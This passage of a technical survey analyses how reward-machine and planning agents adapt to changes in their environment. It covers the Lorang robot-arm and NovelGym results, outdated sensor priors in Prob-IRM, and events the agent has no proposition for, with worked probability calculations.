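As printed, this does not enforce the order. A robot that places the can in the dark and turns on the light afterwards also satisfies it. Nesting the conditions would fix this:

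F (light ∧ X F (picked ∧ X F (placed ∧ ¬picked)))

The pseudocode generates a separate formula for each transition between planned states, which include whether the light is on, so the robot in the experiments presumably followed the right order. The published reward rule has no penalty for undoing a step. Unless the code rewards each transition only once, a robot could keep earning reward by repeatedly picking up and dropping the can, as in the DoorKey loop.

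Some provisional operators are wrong, so a plan may not reach its goal. The robot compares its average reward over five episodes with the previous average. If the average has improved, the robot divides the costs of the operators in the plan by 1.05, and otherwise it multiplies them by 1.05. After 15 consecutive updates without improvement, the costs have doubled, and the planner is more likely to choose a different plan.

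### Five obstacles for a robot arm

Lorang and colleagues tested the method in RoboSuite, a simulator in which a robot arm has to put a can in a bin. They introduced five changes, one at a time, and returned each agent to its original skills in between. Behind the locked door, for example, the arm first had to touch a sensor to release the lock and then push the door open. Training stopped at a success rate of 80 percent or after 500,000 steps, and the results average ten runs. Lorang (2026), in *Breaking Task Impasses Quickly*, gives the numbers next to those of the best competing method:

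| Change | Success rate | Best competitor | Steps to adapt | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hole | 0.76 | 0.38 | 290,000 | 400,000 |
| Elevated | 1.00 | 0.88 | 98,000 | 180,000 |
| Obstacle | 0.71 | 0.65 | 385,000 | 370,000 |
| Locked door | 0.92 | 0.89 | 210,000 | 130,000 |
| Light off | 0.80 | 0.77 | 290,000 | 280,000 |

The competitors also combined planning or temporal logic with learning. Reinforcement learning on its own never succeeded within 500,000 steps. The new method had the highest success rate in all five cases, but its lead was large only in the hole case. The 2025 paper reports that the method also adapted fastest in four cases, but the table shows only two. Lorang's later text supports the table. It gives 11 faster results out of 15 for three related systems, a total that is correct only if this method won two and ties count as wins.

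Removing either the reward machine or the curiosity reward made the method worse overall. With the light off, the arm's distance sensor returned the same reading everywhere, and curiosity later led to too much exploration. With the locked door, the reward machine helped little until the arm happened to open the door, because the planner cannot use a transition the robot has never experienced. Planning slows as the list of operators grows, so the robot replans less and less often.

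*Adapting to the "Open World"*, a 2024 paper from Lorang's group, presents a related hierarchical system. The agent recombines skills it already has when a change is local, and trains a new low-level policy when the change is global. Lorang reports that, in a driving simulator, this system adapted to an obstacle on the road in 56,000 steps, compared with 700,000 for the best competitor. On an icy road, both used the full 2 million steps. Ice affects every manoeuvre, so old skills are of little help. Similarly, a reward machine agent should be able to reuse its options when it has to take a detour, but not when the way the robot moves has changed.

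### Measuring adaptation

A single success rate hides much of what happens after a change. Goel, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *NovelGym*, therefore record five numbers: success before the change, the immediate drop, the time to adapt, success afterwards, and the change in the time a task takes. Their agents had to craft a pogo stick in a Minecraft-like grid, a task with 13 steps. A hybrid agent used a planner and trained a new policy only when an action failed. The other agent learned without a planner and continued from its old network weights:

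| Change | Steps to adapt, hybrid | Steps to adapt, learning only | Extra time per task, hybrid | Extra time per task, learning only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trees need an axe | 68,000 | 114,000 | 117 | 63 |
| Trader must be one cell away | 96,000 | 351,000 | 123 | 89 |
| Fences surround the trees | 66,000 | 702,000 | 169 | 91 |
| Crafting table is on fire | 252,000 | 127,000 | 143 | 103 |

Goel and colleagues conclude that hybrid agents adapted faster to every change, but the result for the fire contradicts this. The hybrid agents also ended up with slower solutions in all four cases. (The printed formula for the last measure has the opposite sign, but the table marks lower values as better.) In a fifth test, a chest contained everything needed for the pogo stick, but the hybrid agents never adapted to it because none of their actions failed. An agent that relearns only after a counterexample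 would also miss this kind of opportunity.

### A sensor with an outdated prior

Changes to the event detectors are harder to recognise, because the agent sees the rest of the world through them. The earlier probability of 0.65 after a detection by Prob-IRM's 99 percent sensor rested on a prior of 2 coffee cells among 108. If the building now has 20, the correct figure is

P(coffee | detection) = (0.99 · 20/108) / (0.99 · 20/108 + 0.01 · 88/108) ≈ 0.96

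The sensor is as accurate as before. Detections are more trustworthy only because there is more coffee to detect. An agent that keeps the old prior places itself wrongly in the machine:

| Coffee cells now | Coffee cells the agent assumes | Belief in "has coffee" after a detection | Correct belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 0.65 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.96 | 0.65 |

Underestimating the probability of coffee does little harm. The agent delivers successfully with a belief of 0.65, which gives an error of 0.43 per episode, below Prob-IRM's relearning threshold of 0.6.

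Overestimating the prior is worse. If visits are spread evenly over the grid, 35 percent of detections are false alarms. After each false alarm, the agent walks to the office almost certain that it has coffee, then ends the episode as if it had succeeded. If every episode depends on one such detection, the average error is 1.13, and the agent starts looking for a new machine although the old one is correct. With the right prior, the average would be 0.65, still slightly above the threshold. The outdated prior also distorts the examples used in the search. Most samples of a failed delivery now contain "coffee, office" without success, which counts against the correct machine.

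The agent could update the prior by counting how often the sensor fires. On evenly spread visits, the rate rises from 2.8 percent with 2 coffee cells to 19.1 percent with 20, and

share of coffee cells = (firing rate − 0.01) / 0.98

But a faulty sensor can produce the same rate. If there are still 2 coffee cells and false alarms have risen from 1 to 17.6 percent, the sensor also fires on 19.1 percent of visits. The probability that a detection is correct is then 0.10 rather than 0.96. To tell the two cases apart, the agent needs other evidence, such as the rewards at the office or a few labeled recordings.

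### Estimates that outlast the coffee machine

If someone moves a coffee machine to another cell, Prob-IRM's prior stays correct because it depends only on how many coffee cells there are. Verginis and colleagues' agent estimates the contents of each cell, so it has to unlearn the old location. It starts over when its current label estimates diverge from those it trains on.

Verginis and colleagues show that the estimate depends only on the numbers of positive and negative readings, not on their order. This makes full use of the data in a fixed building, but after something moves, a new reading still counts no more than one from last year.

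With the 99 percent sensor, each detection multiplies the odds of coffee in a cell by 99, and each empty reading divides them by 99. If the agent has detected coffee in a cell 100 times before someone removes the coffee machine, its estimate falls below 0.5 only after 100 empty readings. The estimate stays above 0.999999 for the first 96 of them, so the divergence test is not triggered either. This happens even with the low threshold used in the floor-plan experiments, where a single estimate moving from 0.5 to 0.505 would trigger the test. The agent could avoid this delay by capping its estimates. With a cap of 0.999, two empty readings would bring the estimate down to 0.09.

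How the agent should treat its old traces depends on why the estimate changed. If the coffee was never in that cell, the old labels were wrong, and the agent could correct them from the positions it visited. If the coffee has moved, the old labels were right at the time, and relabelling the traces with the new map would make a real delivery look like an office visit without coffee that received a reward of 1. Verginis and colleagues discard all stored traces at a restart, which is safe in both cases but wastes valid evidence in the second.

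A sensor that stops working can mislead the agent more than having no sensor. If the agent still assumes the sensor is 99 percent accurate, it treats the lack of a signal as strong evidence that there is no coffee and lowers the probability of coffee from 0.02 to 0.0002, even on the coffee machine's cell. If it knew the sensor had failed, it would keep the probability at 0.02. In either case, the agent can no longer detect coffee, so the reward machine loses one of its inputs.

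### Events without a proposition

A reward can depend on an event that the agent has never had a detector for. Parac and colleagues formally require the labels to contain enough information to determine the reward and the end of the episode. A move to new surroundings can break this requirement even if the reward rule stays the same. Suppose the office accepts coffee only from a robot with a badge. In the old building, every robot received a badge at the entrance. In the new building, the badges lie on a desk, and the agent has no proposition for them. The sequence "coffee, office" now earns 1 if the robot has picked up a badge and 0 if it hasn't.

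Unlike the coffee that the one-state machine left out, the badge is not in the vocabulary, so more traces do not help. An exact learner finds no machine that fits. A learner that tolerates noisy rewards may treat the badge's effect as noise. If the robot happens to have a badge on 60 percent of deliveries, the learned machine can at best predict an average reward of 0.6, and it gives the agent no reason to fetch a badge. The learner may also use a substitute for the badge. If the desk is next to mark B, a machine that requires B predicts the rewards well until someone moves the desk.

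In a small grid, Hyde and Santos's method could find the missing event without having a name for it, by identifying it as a step onto or off the desk's cell. If the desk moved, the agent would have to find a new trigger.

Operator discovery has the same limit. Lorang and colleagues' robot can learn that opening a door makes the bin reachable because it already has a property for open doors. It forms new operators but no new properties, and Lorang and colleagues list the need for a reliable detection function among the method's limitations. The NovelGym simulator can automatically add new objects and actions to the agent's inputs, but a real building does not. *Novelty Adaptation Through Hybrid Large Language Model (LLM)-Symbolic Planning* (Lu, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) adds a language model to planning and reinforcement learning for cases where the robot has no operator for a new object.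 A language model could also propose the word "badge", and ARM-FM shows that a language model can write event detectors, at least for a simulator whose internal state it can read.

In traces recorded before the agent had a badge detector, a missing badge label does not mean that the robot had no badge. Traces recorded before there was a printer detector have the same problem. The old traces should record the badge as unknown, which is possible in Prob-IRM because it uses probabilities for events. Every robot in the old building had a badge, so the designer could enter a badge probability of 1 at the start of each trace from that building.
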